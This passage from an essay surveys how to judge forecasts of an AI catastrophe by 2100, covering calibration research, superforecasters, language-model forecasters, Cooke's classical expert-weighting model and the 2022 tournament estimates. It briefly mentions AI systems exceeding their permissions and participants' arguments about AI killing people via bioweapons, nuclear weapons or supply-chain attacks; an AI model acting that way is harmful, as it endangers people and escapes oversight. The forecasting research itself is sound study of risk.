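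To compare candidate questions, they propose an "Evidence Ratio". Skilled forecasters estimate the probability of catastrophe twice, first supposing that the answer to the nearer question is yes, then supposing that it is no. The ratio is the gap between the two average estimates divided by how much the forecasters typically disagree under either answer. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If the averages are 15 percent and 5 percent and the typical disagreement is 5 percentage points, the ratio is about 2.

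A high ratio shows that forecasters agree the question matters. They could all be wrong about that, and learning the answer to the nearer question would not reveal the mistake.

Even a question with a high ratio may not help us choose between two forecasters. Suppose both give a 50 percent chance to AI passing the programming test. If it passes, the 10 percent forecaster will move to 16 percent and the 1 percent forecaster to 1.6 percent. If it fails, they will move to 4 percent and 0.4 percent. Each will learn something about the risk, but they will still disagree by a factor of ten, and neither will have predicted the result better.

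The outcome favors one forecaster only if the two gave it different probabilities. If one had given a pass 60 percent and the other 30 percent, a pass would have favored the first by a factor of 2, and a fail would have favored the second by a factor of 1.75. Either result would be stronger evidence than a century without catastrophe, which would favor one forecaster by a factor of 1.1. But it would be evidence about their forecasts of programming ability, and would bear on their forecasts of catastrophe only as far as both kinds of forecast come from the same beliefs about AI.

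### Checks of consistency

We can also tell, before anything happens, that a forecaster's 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 is too low given her other estimates. For example, if she gives a 4 percent chance of catastrophe by 2050 and a 10 percent chance between 2050 and 2100 if there is none before, her estimates imply a 13.6 percent chance by 2100.

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, call consistency, meaning similar judgments in comparable cases, a "silver standard" for use when better standards, such as a comparison with the truth, are unavailable. Some evidence also links accuracy to coherence, meaning obedience to the rules of probability. Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, cite earlier research in which giving more weight to coherent forecasters improved the accuracy of a group's combined forecast. *Boosting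 intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (2018) describes "coherentization", a technique that adjusts a person's probabilities until they obey those rules and can make them more accurate.

Consistency checks are better at identifying careless forecasters than at settling disputes between careful ones, because forecasts of 10 percent and 1 percent can both be coherent. A failed check also doesn't show which number to change. The forecaster whose estimates imply 13.6 percent could raise her overall forecast of 10 percent to match, or keep it and lower one of those estimates.

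Asking the same question in two formats is especially useful for checking low probabilities. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that when the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. An employee replied that the format probably mattered less to the tournament's participants, since superforecasters are more used to probabilities and most of the experts had already formed a view. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would still change the estimates enormously, as the commenter answered.

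## Is calibration a general skill or tied to a subject and a time span?

Nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes. Any record the 10 percent forecaster has comes from other questions, mostly on other subjects and over shorter periods, so it supports her forecast only if her skill carries over. Calibration and discrimination may not carry over together. Someone who moves from forecasting elections to epidemics might still know how often she is wrong but no longer be able to tell likely events from unlikely ones, or the reverse.

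### Weather forecasters and physicians

Meteorologists have the best-known record of good calibration. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) describe American programmes in which forecasters gave probabilities for rain and snow and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures, and conclude that forecasters can do this reliably. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review better known in its 1982 version, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) also judged weather forecasters to be quite well calibrated, unlike most other people in the experiments they reviewed.

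The usual fault was overconfidence. In one common kind of experiment, people gave a range that they thought had only a 2 percent chance of missing the true value of an unknown quantity. Between 20 and 50 percent of the true values fell outside these ranges, 10 to 25 times as many as people expected.

*Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead 1981, reprinted 2009) reports a different fault among doctors at an outpatient clinic who estimated the probability that patients had pneumonia. Their estimates were too high, but the doctors responded sensibly to differences in how well symptoms predicted the disease. They resembled forecaster C, who sorted events well but overstated the risk in both of her groups.

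Prompt feedback is the usual explanation for the difference. A meteorologist forecasts the same kind of event every day and sees the result the next day. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, note that racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who also learn quickly how their judgments turned out, are very well calibrated too. A doctor may never find out whether a patient she sent home had pneumonia. She may also have a reason to overestimate the probability, since missing a case can do more harm than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. Lichtenstein and colleagues, however, could not tell whether the forecasters' good results with temperatures came from training, experience, special instructions or the kind of quantity they were predicting.

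Theory also suggests that feedback matters. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, start from Dawid's result that a coherent person who learns each outcome before making her next forecast always expects to be calibrated. Without that feedback, she can expect to be calibrated on a set of exchangeable events only if she regards them as independent. Long-range questions about AI offer little feedback and share causes, so a forecaster can't assume she is calibrated on them just because her forecasts are coherent.

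### The hard-easy effect

Overconfidence also varies with the difficulty of the questions. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, summarize earlier research as showing that people tend to be overconfident on questions they get right 50 to 70 percent of the time and underconfident on those they get right 80 to 100 percent of the time. Their calibration is best in between. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

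Stone and Opel asked 84 students who knew little about art to look at slides of artworks and give the probability that each came from the later of two periods. On the hard slides, the students favored the right period about 57 percent of the time, with an average confidence of about 75 percent. On the easy slides, they were right about 74 percent of the time, with an average confidence of 78 percent. Their accuracy was 17 points higher on the easy slides, but their confidence was only 3 points higher. A tester who used only the easy slides would have found these students fairly well calibrated.

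Part of the hard-easy effect may be a statistical artefact. In many experiments, a person picks one of two answers and states a confidence between 50 and 100 percent. Someone who gets only half the answers right cannot be underconfident, and someone who gets them all right cannot be overconfident. Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson reviewed such studies in 2000 and found that the effect nearly disappeared when they allowed for the ends of the scale and for the use of the same accuracy figure in measuring both difficulty and overconfidence.

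Measured calibration also depends on the choice of questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues had already warned about deceptive questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. If most people get a question wrong, they will look overconfident on it, even if they generally judge their own knowledge sensibly.

Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu made another objection in 1994. As Stone and Opel explain, random error in people's judgments makes a calibration curve flatter than the diagonal, which looks like overconfidence even when nobody is biased. Suppose a person's evidence supports a probability of 0.6 on half the questions and 0.8 on the other half, but each number she states is randomly 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. She says 0.9 only when her evidence supports 0.8, and 0.5 only when it supports 0.6, so the events she puts at 0.9 happen 80 percent of the time and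 those she puts at 0.5 happen 60 percent of the time. Her highest forecasts are too high and her lowest are too low, even though her errors average zero.

A listener can relabel a forecaster's forecasts whether her miscalibration comes from bias or random error, so the cause makes little difference to him. But random error gives him a reason to doubt that calibration carries over from one subject to another. Suppose a forecaster sometimes says 10 percent when her evidence supports 5 percent and sometimes when it supports 15 percent, and is equally prone to both mistakes. In a field where the two kinds of question are equally common, the events she gives 10 percent happen 10 percent of the time, so she is well calibrated. In a field where the 5 percent questions are nine times as common as the 15 percent ones, those events happen only 6 percent of the time, so she is poorly calibrated even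 though her skill is the same.

### What calibration training teaches

If calibration were a general skill, people who learned it on one task should also be well calibrated on others. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people in 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments each, with detailed feedback after every session. Calibration improved, with nearly all the learning taking place after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result.

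Discrimination is harder to teach this way. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal (1992) had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, and feedback on calibration improved their calibration. Stone and Opel, who describe the same experiment, report that the forecasts were about football games and that feedback on discrimination improved nothing. That is not surprising, since a forecaster can't learn which teams are good from being told that she is bad at separating winners from losers.

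Stone and Opel then compared two kinds of training on a single task. After the students had judged 100 slides, 29 saw a graph of their own calibration and received advice on improving it. Another 30 heard a half-hour lecture on the art of the four periods, and 25 received no training. All of them then judged 100 new slides. The table gives the results for the hard slides before and after training. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of correct answers.

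| Training | Overconfidence | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback | 0.188 to 0.106 | 0.048 to 0.039 | 0.293 to 0.259 |
| Art lecture | 0.176 to 0.184 | 0.054 to 0.092 | 0.287 to 0.233 |
| None | 0.188 to 0.168 | 0.055 to 0.056 | 0.286 to 0.273 |

The feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination, but it did not reduce overconfidence, and on the easy slides it raised overconfidence from 0.041 to 0.112. The students seem to have overestimated how much they had learned about art. Stone and Opel conclude that calibration and discrimination are separate abilities that need separate training. The evidence is clearer for overconfidence than for calibration as a whole, because the calibration term did not improve significantly more with feedback than without any training.

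The lecture improved discrimination by teaching facts about art, which would not help anyone forecast football. Advice on calibration could in principle apply to any subject, but Kelly and Mandel's results suggest that people may learn something cruder from it. They tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours. In each test, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements comparing the populations of two cities and answered 20 other questions by giving a range they were 90 percent sure contained a city's population.

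Before the course, the analysts were overconfident about their ranges and underconfident about the true-or-false statements, of which they got 80 percent right. Afterwards they were less confident on both tasks. Their ranges became much better calibrated, but their underconfidence about the statements grew. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other (the correlation was −0.06). Kelly and Mandel think the course mainly taught people to lower their confidence. They point out that its materials contained far more warnings about overconfidence than about underconfidence. The study had no untrained comparison group, and 20 questions give only a rough measure of one person's calibration, which makes a real correlation harder to detect. Still, the growing underconfidence would be hard to explain if the analysts had become better at judging how much they knew.

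A forecaster who was overconfident about elections might learn to move her probabilities toward one half. If she applied the same correction to a 1 percent forecast of an AI catastrophe, she would raise it, but this would improve the forecast only if she was overconfident about AI too.

### From general knowledge to a specialty

Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, tested whether calibration training carries over to a professional subject. Fifty-four students and recent graduates in petroleum engineering answered each question with a range that they were 80 percent sure contained the true value. Among the 25 who received feedback, the share of ranges containing the true value rose from 42 to 59 percent on general-knowledge questions, but it was about 50 percent on petroleum engineering questions, almost the same as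 in the group without feedback.

The trained group did better on the petroleum questions than it had on the first general-knowledge test, so Babadimas and colleagues do not rule out partial transfer. The groups also differed in ways that could have hidden an effect. More of the untrained group had already learned about calibration (72 percent, compared with 40 percent of the trained group), and the researchers moved two people who failed a quiz on the feedback into the untrained group. But even on general knowledge, the trained group was far from 80 percent.

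A person's confidence may be more stable across subjects than her calibration. Babadimas and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Bornstein and Zickafoose, who compared people's answers to general-knowledge questions with their memories as eyewitnesses. Individuals' confidence and accuracy were fairly stable across the two tasks. Training on general knowledge reduced overconfidence about eyewitness memory but did not improve broader measures of calibration or resolution. Kelly and Mandel cite other studies in which skill at calibration did not easily carry over between tasks.

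These findings are compatible. If someone is about 80 percent confident on every subject, her confidence is a stable trait, but she will be well calibrated only on subjects where she is right about 80 percent of the time. A listener who knows that a forecaster is generally cautious or bold therefore knows something about her AI forecasts, but not how far to correct them.

### Forecasting politics

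Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known study of real-world forecasts by experts. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. About 15 percent of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called certain or nearly certain did not.

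Specialists showed hardly better calibration or discrimination in their own fields than people from other fields did. Experts who explained events through one big idea were worse forecasters than those who drew on many, and they did especially badly on long-term questions within their specialties. By contrast, Stone and Opel found that half an hour of art history raised resolution. This may be because the features that distinguish medieval from Renaissance art are better established than the signs that a government is about to fall.

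Political forecasters can be underconfident as well as overconfident. Kelly and Mandel report that an analysis of over 2,000 forecasts by intelligence analysts found underconfidence, and that related work found it strongest where analysts were likely under the most pressure to answer for mistakes. Two groups of professionals forecasting similar events can thus err in opposite directions, perhaps because their jobs reward different things.

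The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led from 2011 to 2015, found stronger evidence of lasting individual skill. Thousands of volunteers answered questions set by a US intelligence research agency, mostly about international politics and economics. Each year the project named the top 2 percent superforecasters and put them in teams together. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70 percent of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between individuals' results in successive years was about 0.65. Luck alone would not produce a correlation that high. But because superforecasters worked together after they were selected, their teammates may account for some of their later success.

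Superforecasters were better than other participants at both calibration and discrimination, and their advantage was not limited to one region or topic. Mellers, Baker and colleagues also gave them laboratory tests of coherence and consistency, and the superforecasters did as well as or better than the other forecasters and a group of undergraduates. This is probably the best evidence that good judgment is partly general. Part of it may be teachable, since Kelly and Mandel cite a study of geopolitical forecasting in which training that included feedback reduced overconfidence.

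The main limit of this evidence is that most of the questions resolved within about a year. Tetlock and Gardner report that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead, so they kept their advantage over that span. But 2100 is more than 70 years away. Superforecasters also got frequent feedback, and many of their questions asked whether something would change within a few months, which it usually didn't. A habit of expecting little change helps on such questions but may mislead a forecaster over a century.

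### Decades ahead

Very few researchers have been able to score forecasts made decades in advance. Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2023) did so in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists had estimated the risk that various countries would acquire nuclear weapons or see their borders change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists did better than the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. As the time span grew, accuracy fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage in the shorter-range forecasts.

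So how far ahead experts can forecast with skill seems to depend on the subject. A country needs years of visible effort to build a nuclear bomb, and an expert can know which countries have started. Borders may change within months after a government collapses. An AI catastrophe could resemble either case. Specialists' knowledge might help decades ahead if the catastrophe required a long series of technical steps they could follow, but it might not if the catastrophe depended on a sudden breakthrough or an accident.

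However, the study only weakly supports any particular number. Hardly any countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and events such as the breakup of the Soviet Union changed many borders at once. With so few independent outcomes, the results are better evidence of whether specialists could pick out the countries at risk than of whether events given a 10 percent chance happened one time in ten.

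### Language models as forecasters

Large language models can answer thousands of questions under the same conditions, so researchers could in principle measure their calibration much more precisely than any person's. But most comparisons with people so far have used a few hundred questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two such comparisons. ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new questions, compared models with the combined answers of experts and of the general public on 200 questions, with each person answering 20. Metaculus, a forecasting website, ran tournaments of about 300 questions between AI systems, then compared a combination of the best systems with about ten expert forecasters on around 100 questions.

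Professional forecasters beat AI systems by a clear margin in early 2025. Metaculus titled its account of the first-quarter results, cited in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". By November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claimed that a system built on language models was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. On three sets of the benchmark's questions, the superforecasters had Brier scores of 0.074, 0.111 and 0.115, while the best earlier AI systems had scored 0.107, 0.133 and 0.145.

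The superforecasters were scored on the median forecast of about eight people per question. That median is usually more accurate than one person's forecast, so matching it is impressive. But the claim comes from the system's own developers, who also describe ForecastBench as relatively easy, and "statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data did not show a difference.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports less favorable results from testing models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, not much better than the 0.25 for always saying one half. The paper compares this with scores of 0.15 to 0.20 for superforecasters and concludes that the models are weak at calibration in particular, more than at forecasting in general. However, the superforecasters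 answered different questions, so comparing the scores may rank the forecasters wrongly, as with Yates's two diagnosticians.

If the weakness is mainly one of calibration, developers could correct it by relabeling a model's forecasts. They could then directly test whether calibration carries over by checking the corrected forecasts on a subject they had not used for the correction. The Kalshi sample is too small for this test, because some of its subject categories contain only one to four questions. Newer models may well score better than those of late 2025, but with so few questions it would be hard to say on which subjects.

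Rare events require even larger samples, as with human forecasters, and shared causes again reduce how much information the samples provide. If the correlation between outcomes were only 0.01, 10,000 questions would provide about as much information as 99 independent ones.

To make sure that a model is forecasting and not reproducing answers from its training data, researchers use questions that resolve after those data end, as in the Kalshi study. The record of a model released in 2025 can therefore cover only a short period, however many questions it answers. Before anyone could score its ten-year forecasts, its developer would probably have replaced it with a model whose calibration might be quite different.

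## When can a record on test questions be carried over to a question without an answer?

Anyone who trusts a forecaster's 10 percent probability of an AI catastrophe because of her record infers how reliable she is on a question without a known answer from how she did on questions with known answers. Experiments suggest that skill carries over only partly from one subject to another, but some of these inferences may still be sound. Engineers make such an inference when they ask experts about the risks of nuclear plants or volcanoes and give more weight to those who did well on test questions.

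### What the inference assumes

Suppose about one in ten of the events to which the forecaster gave 10 percent have happened. To conclude that 10 percent is also a well-judged number for an AI catastrophe, we need three further premises:

- She judged the catastrophe question in the same way as the questions in her record.
- The catastrophe question resembles those questions in its difficulty and in the errors it invites.
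- Nobody selected the record, or the forecaster, because the results looked good.

The first premise fails if she took her probability of an AI catastrophe from a friend. Even if she uses the same method as before, it may be less reliable on the new question. A sailor who judges distances well in clear air will misjudge them in fog, because hazy objects look farther away.

It is easy to overlook the effect of choosing forecasters for their good records. Suppose 1,000 people each assign a probability of 10 percent to each of 20 independent events, and events of this kind actually happen 25 percent of the time. By luck, about 90 people will see two or fewer of their 20 events happen. A journalist looking for well-calibrated forecasters will find those 90, but their records will be no evidence that their next forecasts will be well calibrated.

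### How much error can a record correct?

A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates the limits of even an honest record. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale on which the step from 1 to 2 percent is much larger than the step from 50 to 51 percent. The log-odds of 10 percent are ln(0.1/0.9), or −2.2. Suppose that

stated log-odds = log-odds her evidence supports + personal error + subject error + question error.

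Her personal error is the same on every question. She may overstate all risks, for example. Her subject error is the same on every question about AI, perhaps because she mostly reads people who are alarmed about it. Her question error affects only one question, and might come from overlooking an argument.

In a long record of AI questions, the question errors cancel out, so her average error equals her personal error plus her subject error. We can subtract that average from her forecast of a catastrophe. If her record covers many other subjects but not AI, the subject errors cancel out as well, and we can subtract only her personal error. We can't use any record to correct her question error about the catastrophe.

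For the table, we assume that the three errors are independent, that each has a standard deviation of 1, and that we know nothing else about the question. Each range extends one standard deviation on either side of the forecast, which is 10 percent after any correction.

| Her record covers | Errors that remain | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Personal, subject and question | 1.73 | 2 to 39 percent |
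| Many other subjects | Subject and question | 1.41 | 3 to 31 percent |
| AI | Question | 1 | 4 to 23 percent |

Even if she had a long record on AI questions, the probability her evidence supports would fall outside 4 to 23 percent about a third of the time.

A record in just one other subject, such as elections, may not help at all. Her average error there includes her subject error about elections, and subtracting it brings that error into her AI forecast. With the standard deviations above, the correction adds exactly as much variance as it removes. (Subtracting half of it would help a little.)

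Forecasts of 10 percent and 1 percent differ by 2.4 in log-odds. If two people had evidence supporting the same number and made only question errors, their forecasts would differ by at least that much about 9 percent of the time.

The standard deviation of 1 is arbitrary. A person's record gives some idea of how large her question errors usually are, because random errors make her forecasts too extreme. But her error on a question about AI catastrophe could be larger if that question is harder than the ones in her record.

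### Cooke's classical model

In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, turned this inference into a formal procedure now known as the classical model. Its uses include nuclear safety studies for the European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimates of food-borne disease for the World Health Organization, and decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the island of Montserrat (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*).

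A panel of experts answers two kinds of question. Target questions are the ones the client cares about, which Colson and Cooke (2017) describe in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* as questions that existing data and models cannot adequately answer. Seed questions come from the same field, and the analyst, unlike the experts, knows the answers or will learn them later. For example, a panel on food-borne illness was asked how many of the 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors tested in 2016 contained *Salmonella* (the answer was 200).

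For each question, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the true value is below the lowest, a 50 percent chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95 percent chance that it is below the highest. Her numbers divide the possible values into four bands with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. If she is calibrated, the true values will fall into the bands in roughly those proportions.

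Her calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, match the proportions no better than she did. Suppose the answers to ten seeds fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 into the four bands. With N seeds, a share s of the answers in each band and an expected share p, the test statistic is 2N times the sum of s × ln(s/p):

20 × [2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)] = 20 × (0.555 − 0.243) = 6.2.

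Under the usual approximation (a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom), a calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large about 10 percent of the time, so her score is 0.10. If one more answer had fallen into each outer band, making the counts 3, 2, 2 and 3, the statistic would have been 15.0 and her score 0.002.

A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges. For each question, it is the sum over the bands of p × ln(p/r), where p is a band's probability and r is the share of the whole range of plausible values that the band covers. If that range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23.

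An expert's weight is proportional to the product of her calibration and information scores, or zero if her calibration score is below a cutoff. The analyst sets the cutoff so that the combined forecast, a weighted average of the experts' distributions, gets the best score on the seeds. Calibration scores usually determine the weights because they vary far more than information scores. If the expert with the narrow ranges has a calibration score of 0.002 and the one with the wide ranges has 0.10, the second gets about 11 times as much weight.

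Cooke and colleagues reviewed 49 studies with a total of 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores low enough for a statistician to reject the hypothesis that they were calibrated, though all of them had passed some check of their credentials before joining a panel.

### Do good answers on some seeds predict good answers on others?

Weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally in 32 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, but this comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) argues that such results may not generalize to other quantities. It also argues that judging methods by the product of calibration and information may favor a method built to maximize that product.

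Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the method on questions that had not been used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the answer to the removed question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five.

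Cooke thinks that removing seed questions one at a time is unfair to performance weights. Colson and Cooke explain why with an example in which one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. After five heads and five tails, the experts have done equally well, and their combined forecast is 0.5. Removing a tail makes the first expert look better, so the combined forecast of heads rises to 0.68, even though the removed toss was a tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the forecast always favors the wrong outcome. However, the example relies on an exact tie. Averaged over all possible runs of independent tosses, a removed toss is no harder to predict than a new one, at least for a score that adds up over tosses.

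Cooke's (2008) reply to Clemen, *Response to discussants*, instead split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke gives the probability of at least 20 wins by chance as 0.0012, but that is the probability of at least 21. The correct figure is 0.0047, and even that assumes the two comparisons in each study are independent, although they involve the same experts. Performance weights won both comparisons in nine studies, lost both in two, and won one of the two in the other two studies.

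Later tests used 80 percent of the seeds to set the weights and the rest to judge them, repeating this for every possible split.

| Test | Seeds held out | Performance weights did better in |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Colson and Cooke | 20 percent | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20 percent | 42 of 49 studies |

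The 49 studies include the earlier 33. If the two kinds of weights were equally good, the chance of at least 42 wins would be about two in ten million.

These wins come from narrower ranges. On held-out seeds, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5. Neither combination was clearly miscalibrated, though with ten seeds each test used only two answers. So someone who only wants to know whether a panel's probabilities are reliable has little reason to prefer performance weights, unless she also wants a precise answer. Colson and Cooke also cite a study that compared the panels' middle estimates. In 74 percent of its 75 million heavily overlapping predictions of held-out seeds, the performance-weighted panel's estimate was closer to the truth than the equally weighted panel's.

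Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ by more than luck. They shuffled each panel's answers 1,000 times, so that every imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than those of 95 percent of the shuffled panels, which would happen in only two or three studies if the differences were noise.

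### Honest answers and related seeds

Clemen also asked whether the method gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly on each question, and it does not always do so. An expert whose ten answers split evenly between the two middle bands has a calibration score of 0.55. If she deliberately gives one range far above the likely value, the counts across the four bands may become 1, 4, 5 and 0, which would raise her score to 0.68.

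Cooke replied that rewarding individual answers and getting a good combined forecast are quite different goals. He imagined two people who each make 1,000 forecasts of rain, spread evenly from 5 to 95 percent. One is perfectly calibrated. With the other, it never rains after a forecast of 45 percent or less and always rains after a forecast of 55 percent or more. The miscalibrated forecaster has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.0825 against 0.1675, and Cooke treats this as an argument against scoring forecasts one by one. Yates would have preferred the miscalibrated forecaster, whose forecasts completely separate rain from no rain. Both forecasters get the same information score, so the classical model gives no credit for this kind of discrimination.

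The answers to several seeds can also share a common cause. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examined a panel on political violence in which eight of the 21 seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in eight regions in 2016. An unexpected worldwide surge would make even a calibrated expert miss several of them in the same direction. Calleo estimates that in three such studies, 18 to 21 seeds carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimates depend heavily on how one models the dependence. If the ten seeds in the worked example carried only as much information as six independent ones, the statistic would fall from 6.2 to 3.7 and the calibration score would rise from 0.10 to 0.29.

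Experts' weights can depend heavily on the choice of seeds. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seeds, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights using every possible group of 13 seeds. Seven experts received all the weight with some groups and none with others.

### From seeds to targets

All of these tests use held-out seeds rather than targets. Colson and Cooke note that analysts need experts because they can rarely observe the targets. The held-out seeds come from the same set as the seeds that determined the weights, so the resemblance between old and new questions is built into the test. A target is included because analysts cannot answer it from data, and that may make it harder in ways that no seed is.

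Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their results on held-out seeds "might not extend to the variables of interest" if experts differed because of something peculiar to the seed questions. In response, they offer the shuffling test, which does show that an expert's errors on different seeds have something in common. In the error model, the common part would be her personal and subject errors, but her question error on the target could still be large.

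### Seed questions for an AI catastrophe

The 10 percent forecaster would first have to restate her forecast in terms of a quantity, such as the largest share of people alive that AI will kill in any five-year period before 2101. Her 10 percent chance of a catastrophe implies a 90 percent chance that this share will be below a tenth, so a tenth is her 90th percentile. The seed questions would therefore have to test her 90th percentiles, and ten questions are too few to test these well. Even if a quarter of true values exceeded her 90th percentiles, there would be a 24 percent chance of seeing no more than one such value in ten.

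Measured abilities of AI systems are the easiest source of seed questions. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used such measurements to test panels of language models that estimate cybersecurity risks. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of security tasks and asked a panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. Estimates from the two leading models they tested were off by about 5 percentage points on average. On one set of tasks, the largest error came when the agent being estimated was better than every agent whose results the panel was given. A forecast of catastrophe has to extrapolate in the same way, to systems more capable than any that exist.

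Skill at predicting test results is relevant to only part of the path to a catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes such results as better indicators of whether an ability exists than of how likely or harmful its use would be. Other seeds could be about how long companies took to notice that an AI system had exceeded its permissions, or how many firms installed a safety fix within a month. The nearest seeds for the step from a serious incident to hundreds of millions of deaths would come from pandemics, famines and wars, where the forecaster's subject error may be different. The answers to many seeds about AI would also depend on the general speed of progress, so even a long list of them would provide limited evidence.

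Some studies of AI risk choose or prepare their experts in other ways. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, required either two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Most vetted experts in Cooke's studies had poor calibration scores, which suggests that credentials alone do not ensure good calibration. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives its experts simple calibration exercises and has skilled forecasters question their reasoning.

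Seed questions could at least identify forecasters who deserve little trust. Lorenz and Fritz treat calibration on questions with known answers as a test an estimator must pass, but not as proof that its other estimates are right. If half the true values fell above a forecaster's 90th percentiles for next year's AI test results, an official would have good reason to doubt that forecaster's 90th percentile for deaths.

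## What do the records of AI forecasters say about their catastrophe estimates?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. They also answered questions about the next few years, and the institute has since scored their forecasts on 38 of those questions. Nobody can yet score the catastrophe forecasts, but the 38 scored questions give the forecasters something like a track record.

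### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them online in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organizers later merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the participants debated again and revised their individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organizers gave prizes for good written explanations and, for dates after 2030, used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

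In the tournament, an AI catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which is nearly the same as the 10 percent forecaster's definition. AI extinction means that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports these medians.

| Forecast | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
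| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Only 30 AI experts answered the catastrophe questions, and 29 answered the extinction questions. (Hadshar's table lists 88 superforecasters, although her text gives 80 for the whole tournament.) The 10 percent forecaster's estimate is close to the median AI expert's, while the 1 percent forecaster's is below even the median superforecaster's. Superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons causing a catastrophe this century at 4 percent, higher than their estimate for AI.

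The groups disagreed much less about whether a catastrophe would end in extinction. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 is about 18 percent of their median for AI catastrophe, and the experts' is 25 percent. These ratios are rough, because medians do not combine exactly, but they suggest that most of the disagreement is about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity. In their written explanations, skeptical participants argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that people would defend themselves, and that nobody would put AI in charge of critical systems. Worried participants listed means such as bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

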